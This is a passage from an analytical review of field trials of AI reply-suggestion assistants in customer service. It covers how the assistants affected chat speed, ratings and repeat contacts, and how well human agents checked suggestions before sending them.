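| Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of rated chats scored 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | No change | No change |

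The assumption behind the right-hand column is less plausible than it looks, because an agent who checks a suggestion, rejects it and types something else counts as not having used it, even though reading it took time and may have influenced the reply. Ni and colleagues found that access had no effect on the results of agents who never used a suggestion. But some of those agents may have stopped looking at the suggestions, so the finding is little evidence about agents who read them carefully and reject many. The access figures don't depend on the assumption, so they are safer to rely on.

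### Where the time goes

Access at Alibaba saved agents about three seconds identifying the problem and about five seconds on a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. The gains at the software firm were much larger. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled about 15% more of them per hour, partly by running more at once, and resolved 15% more issues per hour. At the subscription company, agents replied to each message 22% faster, and a second statistical method, designed for staggered rollouts, gave a larger estimate.

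Differences in the work probably explain much of the gap. A chat at the software firm took around 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time diagnosing a technical fault. Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of replies, and the assistant helped mainly with the opening of the chat. The rest of the chat could include waiting for a seller to answer or for approval of a refund, which suggested replies can't speed up.

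When Alibaba's agents used suggestions, customers waited 9.5% less for replies in the opening stage and 7.7% less in the closing stage, when the assistant had largely finished its work. The time agents spent typing did not change. Agents sent more messages for each one they received, while customers wrote shorter messages, sent brief replies such as "okay" more often, and uploaded fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues see this as agents taking a more active part in the conversation.

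Offering a diagnosis at once could also make checking harder. The customer may simply agree and never send a photograph of the damaged shoe, or a longer account of what went wrong, that the agent could compare with the suggested diagnosis. Some customers will correct a wrong diagnosis, but the trial did not measure how often.

At the software firm, the assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the two most common topics and by 14% on moderately rare ones. After adjusting for how common each topic was overall, it shortened chats by 15% on the topics an individual agent had handled least and by 10% on those the agent had handled most. Agents therefore saved the most time on the problems they knew least about, where they were also least likely to recognise a wrong suggestion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew how long each chat took but not whether it had solved the problem, so they could not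 test whether faster answers to unfamiliar questions were also less accurate.

### Pleasanter conversations, unsolved problems

Alibaba's ratings rose slightly, by about 1% of the average rating of 3.46. The share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days did not measurably change from its starting level of 39%. With 95% confidence, access to the assistant changed that share by no more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's standard procedures determine what an agent may offer, and those procedures stayed the same. An assistant can help an agent explain a refund rule faster and more kindly, but the agent still can't offer what the rule forbids.

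At the software firm, the share of issues resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance. Customer satisfaction did not change either. The firm measured it by survey, as the percentage of customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. But the language of customers' messages became clearly more positive, by about half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter.

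Customer sentiment at the subscription company also improved more during chats when the agent had the assistant, by an extra 0.46 points between the first and last message. The benefit depended on why customers had got in touch. According to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, the assistant worked well when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, because it helped agents identify the reason and offer an alternative. When customers complained repeatedly about the same problem, agents replied faster but sentiment barely improved. Many of these customers had recurring delivery problems, which a better-worded message could not fix.

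Fast replies did harm in one situation. Customers often started with a chatbot, and when it had failed to understand them, a very quick reply from an agent made them suspect they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their sentiment, so an agent who takes over from a failed chatbot can probably take a moment to check the suggested reply.

### Who gains

Alibaba's average effects conceal large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into five equal groups by their average customer rating before the trial and estimated the effect of access for each group:

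| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify the issue | Chat duration | Rating | Repeat contacts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.812 | 0.0 |
| Second | −10.4% | −1.6% | +0.185 | −0.1 |
| Middle | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.076 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | −7.1% | +0.3% | −0.024 | −0.3 |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | +1.3% | −0.283 | +0.9 |

Every group identified problems faster. Chats became significantly shorter only for the lowest and middle fifths, and the change in repeat contacts was significant only for the highest. The most striking differences were in ratings, which rose a lot for the lowest fifth and fell for the highest. The highest fifth still had better ratings than the lowest at the end of the trial.

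The pattern was similar at the software firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, resolution and customer satisfaction combined. With the tool, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the highest fifth got no faster and had small but statistically significant falls in resolution and satisfaction. New agents also gained more than experienced ones. Agents with two months in the job did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months did without it.

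At the subscription company, the effect on reply speed was about a third larger for agents with less than 190 days in the job than for those with more. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's figure of a 70% cut in response time is a projection for a hypothetical agent with no experience, so the comparison between actual groups of agents is a better guide.

All three studies therefore support the claim that newer or weaker agents benefit most. The evidence that suggestions harm the best agents is less secure, because of a statistical effect called regression to the mean. An agent's average rating over four weeks depends partly on luck, such as whether the angriest customers left a rating. The agents with the highest averages will include some who had a lucky month, and their ratings will tend to fall the next month whatever software they use. The lowest averages will tend to rise for the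 same reason.

Comparing treated agents with control agents from the same fifth would remove this problem, because luck affects both groups equally. Ni and colleagues describe their estimates as that kind of comparison. However, the regression they report adjusts for each agent and each day, with no separate trend for each fifth, so it may not fully subtract the change among similar agents without the assistant. The estimates also lie close to the simple before-and-after changes among treated agents:

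| Agents by earlier rating | Treated agents' average before | During the trial | Change | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.797 | +0.812 |
| Highest fifth | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.162 | −0.283 |

If low-rated agents without the assistant had also recovered, as regression to the mean predicts, the estimated effect for the lowest fifth should have been well below 0.797. The paper gives before-and-after ratings by fifth only for agents with access, so readers cannot tell how much of the pattern is due to luck. The lowest-rated agents probably benefited, since they used the assistant most, but 0.812 points may be much too high. The decline among the highest-rated agents could be partly or wholly an artefact.

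Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by plotting issues resolved per hour for agents of low, middling and high skill. All three groups improved after getting the tool, which is good evidence that the productivity gains are real. But the check did not cover resolution or satisfaction, where the best agents did worse. Regression to the mean could have produced that pattern in both studies, so the two studies' agreement about top agents is weaker support than it first appears.

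### Why good agents might do worse

If the decline is real, over-reliance is an obvious possible explanation, since good agents might have sent mediocre suggestions instead of writing careful answers. Ni and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call workflow disruption. They argue that the assistant led top-rated agents to switch between chats more often, so each customer waited longer.

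Suppose an agent is halfway through arranging Maria's refund when a new customer appears. The assistant supplies a diagnosis of the new customer's problem, so the agent deals with that first. Maria gets tired of waiting, closes the chat and contacts the company again a few minutes later. Her problem remains unsolved, even though the agent hasn't sent her a wrong answer.

Several of the trial's measurements fit this account. Using suggestions increased the time that the top-rated fifth of agents spent away in other chats by an estimated 27%, while no other fifth had an increase. Their customers waited 9% longer for replies overall and 19% longer in the closing stage. The rate of customers returning within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but the rate between ten minutes and three days hardly changed. This timing makes interrupted conversations a more likely explanation than wrong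 answers, because a customer given a wrong refund date would usually take longer to discover the mistake. All these figures estimate the effect of using suggestions in every chat. Top-rated agents used them in only 18% of chats, so the actual changes were about a fifth as large.

However, the 27% increase in time away was only marginally significant. About half of the top-rated agents' switches took them to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant was most helpful. The share was 60% for the lowest-rated agents, so this does not explain why only the top-rated agents did worse. Regression to the mean may also have contributed. Before the trial, longer absences from a chat went with lower ratings and more repeat contacts. Agents with unusually high ratings in one month may therefore also have had unusually short absences that month. Their ratings would then tend to fall and their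 absences to lengthen.

Ni and colleagues tested four alternatives to their account:

- Top-rated agents might have received harder cases or worse suggestions. In fact, the mix of issues was almost the same in every fifth, and the assistant's diagnosis matched the category that the agent finally recorded about equally often.
- They might have relied too much on poor suggestions. They used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest-rated agents, and like everyone else used them more when the diagnosis matched.
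- They might have spent too long deciding whether to accept. Their replies did not slow down in the opening stage, when they had to make that decision.
- They might have had more chats to handle. Top-rated agents with and without the assistant had similar numbers of chats, both at once and in total.

The evidence against over-reliance is the least convincing of these. It rules out a crude form in which top agents accept almost anything. However, the test compared diagnoses by broad categories such as refund, exchange and repair, and about 77% of chats were about refunds. A suggested reply that correctly identified a refund problem but got the amount or date wrong would count as a match, so the test would not have detected whether good agents had stopped checking those details.

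Brynjolfsson and colleagues take over-reliance more seriously, suggesting that the tool may have distracted the best agents or tempted them to accept an adequate suggestion when they could have written a better answer. The best agents' use of suggestions rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though they gained little from it. This is consistent with over-reliance, but also with a reasonable choice to save effort and accept slightly lower quality. Neither study measured how often the best agents accepted wrong suggestions.

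### What happened when the suggestions stopped

Agents who work faster with an assistant may have learned from it, or they may just be copying its suggestions. This matters for checking because an agent who understands the problem has some chance of noticing a bad suggestion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues investigated whether agents had learned by studying technical failures that left them without suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats that received no suggestion, normally 30 to 40%, rose to nearly 100% that morning.

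When the tool was working, chat times fell by 10 to 15% almost at once and then stayed fairly level. Agents who had only been copying suggestions should have returned to their old pace during outages. Those who had used the tool for about a month nearly did, but after about three months of access, agents finished chats faster than before even when the tool was down. The immediate gain therefore seems to have come from the suggestions themselves, and part of the later gain from what agents had learned.

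The researchers then divided agents into thirds by how often they had followed suggestions in their first month. The third who followed them most worked faster during outages, but the third who followed them least did not, even after having the tool for a long time. This may be because agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. But the agents chose how closely to follow the tool, and people who are keen to try suggestions may also learn faster.

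The outage estimates are imprecise and look too large. Chat time fell by around 15 to 25% during outages, more than when the tool was working. Losing the suggestions is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way, perhaps easier. The gradual improvement over several months is more persuasive than the size of the effect.

The outage analysis also measured how long chats took, but not whether they solved the customer's problem. Agents may have learned to diagnose faults, or they may have memorised phrases that ended conversations sooner. They may also have learned mistakes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, a tool trained on old conversations could spread outdated practices. An agent who had learned an old rule from the tool would find it familiar, and so be less likely to question it when it appeared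 again. The outages could not show whether agents had become better at spotting wrong suggestions, because the tool made no suggestions during an outage.

### Errors that none of these measures count

None of these trials counted escaped errors, the wrong suggestions that reach customers. A customer's rating or tone at the end of a chat reflects how the conversation felt, because the customer has not yet had time to find out whether the answer was correct. Ratings can therefore rise when an assistant makes replies faster and kinder, even if more of the replies are wrong. Some errors would themselves raise ratings, such as giving a customer a refund that the policy does not allow. In addition, most of Alibaba's customers left no rating.

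The subscription company study also used a language model to score agents' messages for empathy, information and solutions. All three scores rose, empathy the most. A higher information score does not necessarily mean that messages were more accurate, since a detailed message can still contain errors such as a wrong date.

Repeat contacts pick up only some errors, although they look more objective. If an agent tells Maria that her refund has gone through when the warehouse never logged her parcel, she may well get in touch again. But a customer may never notice that a refund was £5 too small, or that she paid for return postage when the seller should have. Another may notice but decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble. Customers also discover some errors too late for the measure to count them. If Maria hears on a Monday that her money will arrive by Friday, she will discover the mistake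 on Friday, after Alibaba's three-day window has closed.

Repeat contacts also include many cases in which the agent made no mistake. A customer may come back to ask for an update or dispute a correct decision. Because so many chats lead to another contact anyway, a modest number of extra errors can easily go unnoticed.

An invented example shows how many errors Alibaba's trial could have missed. Suppose that agents with the assistant send a suggestion in 25% of chats, that 5% of those suggestions are wrong, and that the agents would have got these cases right without it. Wrong suggestions then affect 1.25% of chats, or 5,000 a day on a platform with 400,000 daily requests. If 30% of those customers come back within three days because of the error, repeat contacts rise by just under 0.4 percentage points, which the trial could not reliably distinguish from no change. The assistant could also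 prevent mistakes that agents would otherwise have made, which could offset the new ones in the overall figure.

The software firm's resolution rate has similar weaknesses. An algorithm scored each agent monthly, using the text of the chats and customers' later dealings with the firm. A customer who thanks the agent for a wrong answer and never returns could easily count as a success. Agents also had a financial interest in the score, because they earned bonuses, usually for handling more chats an hour and resolving a larger share of them. Managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20 to 40% of take-home pay.

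To count escaped errors, a company would need to randomly sample chats from agents with and without the assistant and have reviewers compare each reply with the order record and the policy in force that day. The reviewers should not know which agents had the assistant. They would also need the suggestions themselves, including those that agents rejected, because the replies alone would not show how many errors agents caught.

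## Activity logs: what agents accept, edit and ignore

Activity logs record whether an agent sent a suggested reply, edited it or ignored it, and sometimes how long that took. Customer ratings and repeat contacts come only after the agent has chosen what to send. The fullest evidence comes from Alibaba's four-week trial, which covered text chat, not phone calls.

### How often agents used suggestions

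Ni and colleagues recorded what agents with the assistant did in 543,651 chats:

| What the agent did | Share of all chats | Average of agents' daily rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a suggestion unchanged | 17.1% | 21.9% |
| Edited a suggestion and sent it | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| Either | 21.5% | 28.7% |

The right-hand column gives every agent's day the same weight, however many chats the agent handled. If one agent uses a suggestion in 5 of 10 chats and another in 5 of 40, they use suggestions in 20% of their combined chats, but the average of their two rates is 31%. The gap between Alibaba's columns therefore implies that agents with fewer chats in a day used suggestions in a larger share of them.

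Both columns count chats, not individual suggestions. The assistant offered a diagnosis and a solution, and a chat counted as use if the agent sent either one. An agent who sent every diagnosis and no solutions would score 100% while ignoring half of what the assistant offered. Companies can usefully compare their acceptance rates only if they count the same thing.

Among Alibaba's agents, 17.9% never used a suggestion, 6.2% used one in every chat, and the rest were spread widely in between. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that a worker will delegate either everything or nothing. About a quarter of the agents fit that description, but most used suggestions in only some chats, perhaps because suggestions suited some chats better than others.

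The agents who never used a suggestion avoided sending wrong ones but also got no benefit from the right ones. The log is not enough to show that agents who used a suggestion in every chat relied on them too heavily, because they could have sent only the harmless one of the two suggested lines, or corrected a bad suggestion before sending it.

Agents who were newer, had lower ratings or had longer chats before the trial tended to use suggestions more. The lowest-rated fifth of agents were 21 percentage points more likely to use a suggestion than the highest-rated fifth. The type of chat made much less difference. The same agent was about 1 to 2 points more likely to use a suggestion for a refund, shipping fee, exchange, reshipment or repair than for other issues, and 0.8 points more likely when the customer was making first contact. A centre's overall acceptance rate may therefore depend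 more on which agents are working than on what customers ask.

### Use when agents are busier

The logs allow two comparisons of workload and suggestion use, with very different results. The first is between agents. Those who had averaged one more open chat before the trial used suggestions 10.7 percentage points less, after adjustment for their age, sex, time in the job, ratings and chat length. Workload may not explain this difference, because agents who can run many chats at once may type faster or know the reply library better, and so need less help.

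The other comparison is between each agent's own busier and quieter chats. Each extra open chat lowered use by only 0.6 points. If the effect is the same for every added chat, going from one open chat to five would lower use by 2.4 points.

This second comparison is the better test of the two predictions about busy periods. Its direction favours the idea that hurried agents stop reading suggestions over the idea that they accept more unchecked, although agents later told Alibaba that they relied on the assistant most at peak times. The effect is small enough that both things could be happening and largely cancelling out. Researchers would need to check whether agents accepted a larger share of wrong suggestions when they had more chats open. The comparison also adjusts for the day but not the hour, so customers who write at busy times may differ from those who write at quiet ones.

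### Growing use over time

Alibaba's agents sent more suggestions unchanged as the trial went on, while the share of chats in which they edited one stayed roughly flat. Ni and colleagues attribute the overall rise in use to growing familiarity with the tool.

As agents become familiar with the suggestions, they may get better at judging them or become careless, and either could explain the increase in unchanged replies. Agents who have learned which suggestions are reliable can send those at once and ignore the rest, which reduces under-reliance without letting more errors through. If they have only got used to clicking, they will send more suggestions of every kind, including wrong ones.

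At the business-software firm, too, agents followed suggestions more closely over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the rise was especially large among agents who were sceptical at first. Part of the sceptics' rise could be regression to the mean, if they were simply the agents who used suggestions least in their first weeks.

Agents who followed the software's suggestions more closely also had larger productivity gains. This is weak evidence that they chose well, because accepting a reply without checking it is the fastest way to use it. Some agents may also have had more chats of the kind the tool handled well, which would have raised both their use of suggestions and their speed.

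The firm's best agents also used suggestions more, despite the slight fall in the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if skilled agents write fewer original answers, later versions of the software, trained on their conversations, will have less to learn from when new problems arise. If a company treats every accepted reply in its logs as a good example, it will also train its next model on the errors that agents missed.

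### Do agents prefer the right suggestions?

Ni and colleagues came closest to measuring checking in the field by comparing the assistant's suggestions with agents' own records. Agents must select an issue category at the end of each chat. The researchers used keywords to identify the category that the suggestion implied, then checked whether it matched the agent's selection.

Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched the final category and 19.1% of those that did not. If a match means the suggestion was right, the discrimination score is 0.228 − 0.191, or about 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

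The same figures give an estimate of *d′*, the measure of how well people can tell right from wrong regardless of how readily they accept. An agent stops a suggestion by not using it, so agents stopped 80.9% of the wrong suggestions (the hit rate) and 77.2% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). Then

*d′* = *z*(0.809) − *z*(0.772) ≈ 0.874 − 0.745 ≈ 0.13

Someone with a *d′* of 0.13 who saw a right suggestion and a wrong one side by side would pick the right one about 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The figure is low in every group of agents:

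| Agents by earlier rating | Used when category matched | Used when it did not | Implied *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 0.09 |
| Second | 26.7% | 22.6% | 0.13 |
| Middle | 23.1% | 19.7% | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 19.1% | 16.0% | 0.12 |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 0.16 |

Ni and colleagues note that the figures do not show the top-rated agents to be better than the others at detecting errors.

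There are good reasons to think that a category match is a poor measure of whether a suggestion is correct, so agents may have checked more than these results appear to show, which is hardly at all.

#### What counts as a match

About 69% of suggestions contained keywords for one of the five main categories. Another 24% were general, such as "How may I help you?" or a line about delivery progress, and the remaining 7% contained none of the keywords. Ni and colleagues counted the last group as mismatches, and the general suggestions as matches only if the customer was making first contact.

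The usage figures also show roughly how common mismatches were. If *m* is the share of suggestions that matched, then

21.5% = *m* × 22.8% + (1 − *m*) × 19.1%

which gives an *m* of about 65%. Repeating the calculation for each fifth of agents gives 65 to 68%, so about a third of suggestions were mismatches. This does not mean that a third were wrong.

If Alibaba had assigned the suggestions to chats at random, roughly 61% of chats would have had a match, not far below the actual 65%. Since 54% of suggestions concerned refunds and about 77% of chats ended in the refund category, refunds alone would produce a match in 42% of chats. The other four categories would add between 1 and 2 points. If general suggestions were spread evenly, those that reached first-time contacts would add another 18. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that matched suggestions may have been only slightly better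 than unmatched ones.

In that case, even careful agents would appear to choose almost at random. If 80% of matched suggestions and 65% of unmatched ones were right, and agents used 28% of the right suggestions but only 3% of the wrong ones, their true *d′* would be 1.3, ten times the estimate. Yet they would still use 23.0% of matched suggestions and 19.3% of unmatched ones, almost exactly what Ni and colleagues found.

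The categories are also too broad to show whether agents caught errors of detail, such as a wrong refund date.

#### When the suggestion shapes the record

Agents could also look better at checking than they were, because they pick the final category after seeing the suggestion and may pick the one in the suggestion. A customer who accepts a wrong diagnosis could steer the chat towards it too.

The figures imply that the categories matched in about 69% of chats where the agent used a suggestion and 64% of chats where the agent did not. If using a suggestion led agents to record its category in 5 more chats out of every 100, that would explain the whole apparent preference for right suggestions.

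To avoid this problem, reviewers who had not seen the suggestion could assign the category themselves from the customer's messages and the order record.

#### Unread and edited suggestions

The comparison also counts a suggestion as stopped when the agent never looked at it or had already memorised a stock answer, which makes the difference between right and wrong suggestions harder to see.

If agents looked at only 30% of suggestions, chosen without regard to whether they matched, they would have to use 76% of the matched suggestions they looked at and 64% of the unmatched ones to produce the same totals. Among the suggestions they looked at, *d′* would be 0.36, which is still low but nearly three times the value for all suggestions.

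Pooling different kinds of agent also lowers the estimate of *d′*. Agents who use every suggestion or none show no preference among suggestions, even if they notice differences between them. If these agents handled a share of chats proportional to their number, excluding them would raise *d′* to about 0.18.

Ni and colleagues counted an edited suggestion as used, even if the edit corrected a mistake. Agents edited the suggestion in about a fifth of the chats in which they used one, so separate figures for suggestions sent unchanged would be more informative.

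The estimate of 0.13 is therefore consistent with agents checking very little, or with agents reading few suggestions but checking those quite well. It is not good evidence that Alibaba's agents were unable to recognise errors.

### Six to eight seconds

Ni and colleagues also report that agents' average time to adopt or reject a suggestion ranged from 6.1 seconds for the middle fifth of agents to 7.7 seconds for the lowest-rated fifth. The highest-rated fifth took 6.4 seconds. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between chats, the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths was small and could easily have been due to chance. The adjusted comparison covers 73,659 chats, about one in seven of those handled by agents with the assistant.

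Decision time is described as the time to adopt or reject a suggestion, which leaves some doubt about what it includes. If the clock starts when a suggestion appears, the measured time may include seconds the agent spends typing to another customer. If it starts when the agent turns to the suggestion, almost all of the measured time could be reading and thinking. The end point of a rejection is also unclear, because an agent can reject a suggestion by ignoring it.

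Seven seconds leaves little time for checking, even if the agent spends all of it on the suggestion. The agent has to read two lines, which are probably longer than what the agent would have typed. Ni and colleagues estimate that using suggestions in every chat would lengthen agents' messages in the opening stage by nearly 8 Chinese characters. Over whole chats, agents' messages average about 16 characters.

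After reading the lines and comparing them with the customer's message, an agent might have time to glance at the order panel. In Maria's case, the agent could see there whether the company had issued a refund, but would rarely have time to search the library for the rule on card payments or read her earlier chats.

Lijo's search formula illustrates how much screen layout matters. With the invented average of 49 seconds to find an error, an agent who spent seven seconds entirely on checking would catch about 13% of errors. If the relevant record were already in view and the average fell to 10 seconds, the agent would catch half of them in the same time.

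An average decision time can also hide a few thorough checks. An agent who decides on nine suggestions in 2 seconds each and spends 50 seconds on the tenth has an average of 6.8 seconds. If only the tenth looked doubtful, this could be a sensible way to work. The spread of decision times, and whether agents spent longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones, would be much more informative than the average.

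The number of clicks also doesn't show whether agents checked a suggestion. Agents made an average of 2.3 to 2.7 clicks, although sending a suggestion unchanged takes only one. They could have used the extra clicks to open an order record, or just to place the cursor in the chat box or copy some text. The researchers' measure of switching between chats can't identify checks either, because it relies on the messages that agents send. An agent who spends half a minute reading an order history sends nothing in that time, just like an agent who is waiting for the customer.

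### Reading a high acceptance rate

An acceptance rate is more useful when the company knows how many suggestions are wrong. Suppose reviewers find that 10% are wrong, and an agent accepts 95% of all suggestions without editing any. Correct suggestions make up 90% of the total, so the agent must be accepting at least half of the wrong ones.

The general rule is that the share of suggestions that are both wrong and accepted is at least the acceptance rate minus the share that are right. It can't exceed either the acceptance rate or the share that are wrong. With 10 wrong suggestions in every 100, the limits are:

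| Acceptance rate | Fewest wrong suggestions sent | Most wrong suggestions sent |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 0 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 | 10 |

At Alibaba's rate of use, the agents could have sent all of the wrong suggestions or none, so low acceptance doesn't prove that agents checked carefully. High acceptance isn't always proof of carelessness either. If the software were right 98% of the time, an agent could accept 95% of suggestions without sending a wrong one.

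As the software improves, it also becomes harder to tell careful agents from careless ones by their acceptance rates. When 98% of suggestions are right, an agent who checks perfectly accepts 98% and one who never checks accepts 100%. An agent who checks well but rejects a few good suggestions out of personal taste might accept 93%. A manager who set a 95% target would penalise that agent and reward the one who never checks.

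Decision times alone don't show whether an agent checked a reply that needed checking. A reply that an agent accepts in two seconds may be a refund promise that the agent never verified, or it may be "How may I help you?", which needs no verification. A company could learn more by logging whether the agent opened the payment record before sending a refund date, although the agent might still have misread the record.

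Having reviewers judge a random sample of used and unused suggestions would reveal more, but the sample must be large when errors are rare. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 errors. If agents accepted 10 of those 20, the true share of wrong suggestions they accept could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

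## Surveys and interviews: what agents say about checking

Logs show what agents sent but not why. In surveys and interviews, agents can explain why they ignored a suggestion, describe corrections that no system records, and say whether managers discourage them from overriding the software. But they rarely learn of the errors they miss, so they can't say how many there were, and an agent who misses many may sincerely describe herself as careful.

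### Alibaba's survey

Alibaba ran its own anonymous survey through its workplace platform, Ali Ding, five months after the trial and received 834 valid responses. If the company sent the survey to all 2,895 agents who had the assistant during the trial, about 29% replied. Agents with no interest in the assistant may have been less likely to respond.

Ni and colleagues report that 4.6% of respondents said they always followed the assistant's suggestions, 41.6% often did, 47.1% sometimes did and 6.7% never did. In the trial, 17.9% of agents had never used a suggestion, so either non-users skipped the survey or some of them had since started using the assistant. A rate of use can't be calculated from the survey answers, because agents may mean different things by "often" and "sometimes". "Follow" is also broader than the log's definition of use. An agent who reads the suggested diagnosis, agrees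 with it and types their own reply has followed the suggestion, but the log doesn't count this as use.

Alibaba also asked when agents tended to follow suggestions, and let them tick more than one condition:

| Condition | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Peak hours or a high workload | 66.9% |
| Complex cases that require a look at the customer's history | 52.4% |
| Simple cases | 28.2% |
| A light workload | 8.8% |

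The low figure for simple cases fits the prediction that agents can answer routine questions faster from memory than by reading a suggestion. The figure for complex cases is more worrying, because agents may be using the assistant to avoid reading the customer's history. The right reply depends on that history, so they would have nothing to check the suggestion against. More reassuringly, agents may instead use the one-line diagnosis to decide what to look for in the history. About three-quarters of both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked respondents agreed that suggestions helped them understand cases, which is compatible with either explanation.

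Agents in the top performance rank liked the assistant somewhat less than those in the bottom two. In the top rank, 62.4% found it helpful, compared with 71.2% in the bottom two, and 67.7% thought it made them faster, compared with 77.5%. With only 93 respondents in the top rank and 191 in the bottom two, these gaps could be due to chance.

Of the 35 top-ranked agents who answered the open question at the end of the survey, 18 (51%) raised concerns about accuracy. Ni and colleagues take the survey as a sign that high performers frequently verified suggestions before using them. The comments support this only weakly, because an agent who distrusts the assistant might simply ignore it instead of checking its suggestions. The 18 were also only about a fifth of all the top-ranked agents who took the survey. In the trial, the best agents decided on suggestions about as quickly as everyone else.

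### Why agents say they use suggestions most when busy

Two-thirds of the respondents said they followed suggestions at peak times. In the trial's logs, though, a given agent was slightly less likely to use a suggestion when more chats were open.

Part of the conflict may come from the difference between a count and a rate. Suppose an agent follows a suggestion in 20% of her 40 busy-hour chats and 30% of her 10 quiet-hour chats. That makes eight in busy hours and three in quiet ones. She could truthfully say that most of the suggestions she follows come at peak times, even though she is more likely to follow one in a quiet chat.

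Agents can also be busier at peak hours without having more chats open. An agent may have three chats open both on a slow morning and during an evening rush, but in the evening a new customer appears as soon as a chat ends, leaving no time to recover. The log comparison would treat the two periods as equally busy. This explanation is only partial, because peak hours probably bring more open chats as well. If agents used suggestions much more at those times, some of the increase should have appeared in the logs.

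An agent is also likely to remember the suggestion that helped her when four customers were waiting, and to forget the dozens she scrolled past. Some agents may have ticked being busy as a reason for relying on the software because it sounded respectable. At least 24% of respondents ticked neither of the two options about workload.

The respondents were not quite the same people as the trial participants. Every agent in the trial had been in the job for less than a year in January 2024, so none could have reached two years by the survey. Yet 19.1% of respondents, about 159 people, reported more than two years. Unless they were counting earlier jobs, they came from outside the trial and got the assistant when Alibaba released it to everyone. These agents alone can't explain the conflict, because even if all 159 had ticked the peak-hours option, 59% of the remaining respondents would have ticked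 it too. Habits may also have changed in five months, since use was still rising when the trial ended.

The logs are better evidence of how often agents used suggestions, and the survey of what agents wanted from them. Neither source shows whether agents checked suggestions less at peak times.

### Correcting the assistant during phone calls

The main evidence on phone calls comes from Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, who spent a week at one regional call centre of a power utility in China. They watched agents work, interviewed 13 of them on site, including two team leaders, and asked some to demonstrate tasks on screen. Three of the authors work for Guangxi Power Grid, an electricity company, so the agents may have been guarded in their criticism.

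The agents mostly described checking records of what the customer had said, in transcripts and forms, rather than suggested replies. The assistant transcribed the call with a delay of about a second, labelled the customer's emotions, and drafted the form agents use to record each call. Similar errors could affect suggested replies on phone calls, because software that uses a faulty transcript would base its suggestions on the wrong facts.

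Agents reported many transcription errors. The assistant often failed to recognise Cantonese or strong accents, and it confused words that sound alike. It split phone numbers into pieces, so agents had to enter the numbers by hand. It sometimes missed part of the audio when a call came in. One agent said it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes of a call lasting more than half an hour, and those calls often involved upset customers or many follow-up questions.

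Even so, agents valued the transcript. One scrolled back through it to find addresses he had forgotten, and said he couldn't do without it. When his headset failed and he could no longer hear a customer, he continued the call by reading the customer's words on screen.

In these uses, an agent who heard an address clearly can spot a mistake in the transcript at once, but she hardly needs the transcript then. When she does need it, because the customer spoke too fast or she has forgotten what he said, she has nothing to compare it with. She can still read the address back to him, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require another screen. She can also ask a customer to confirm an address in chat, but she has to wait for him to type an answer.

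Agents could check the emotion labels without extra effort because they could hear the customer's tone for themselves. One complained that the assistant relied on volume and labelled ordinary loud speech as a bad attitude. Most agents ignored the labels, which fits the theory that people learn how reliable a system is only when they verify its output. However, the interviews can't establish how often the labels were wrong, and Qin and colleagues had no logs to compare with the agents' accounts.

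The forms created more work because the assistant kept revising its draft during the call, and agents usually had to trim it and rewrite it in the utility's standard terms. One team leader preferred to describe simple problems without the draft, in a sentence or two, because "by the time I finish editing, I might've done it faster". The address field caused even more trouble, because the assistant used the address to choose which power supply unit would handle the job, and a mistake could send the job to the wrong one. The same team leader said that accepting the default without checking it would produce many errors, and that correcting each one meant going through the same pop-up window again.

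Managers can easily overlook this checking work because a completed form doesn't show whether the assistant filled it in correctly or the agent spent two minutes repairing it. Qin and colleagues list adapting to the assistant's quirks and making its output comply with company rules among the burdens it added. They could not tell whether the assistant made the job more or less stressful overall.

### Mood, and the fear that work becomes clicking

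Agents at the American meal-delivery company recorded their mood over a longer period, from January to October 2021, while the company was introducing suggested replies in chat. At the end of each working day, they rated their mood on a seven-point scale from very unhappy to very happy and recorded whether they had worked in chat, email or phone.

Zhang and Narayandas found that with the assistant, mood rose among agents who worked only in chat but fell among those who also covered email or phone, so that average mood declined. Agents in the second group were unhappier on days when they worked outside chat, but their mood improved on chat days. Zhang and Narayandas conclude that the assistant raised agents' expectations, so that work without it felt worse than before. Their interviews with agents supported this.

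The assistant also made agents more likely to report a neutral or good mood instead of a bad one, but less likely to choose "very happy" over a milder degree of happiness. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that the assistant's replies relieved stress but took away some of the satisfaction of solving a problem, and they warn that the job could turn into "a mere clicking exercise". That phrase is their interpretation, while the agents they interviewed talked about how rewarding it was to help customers.

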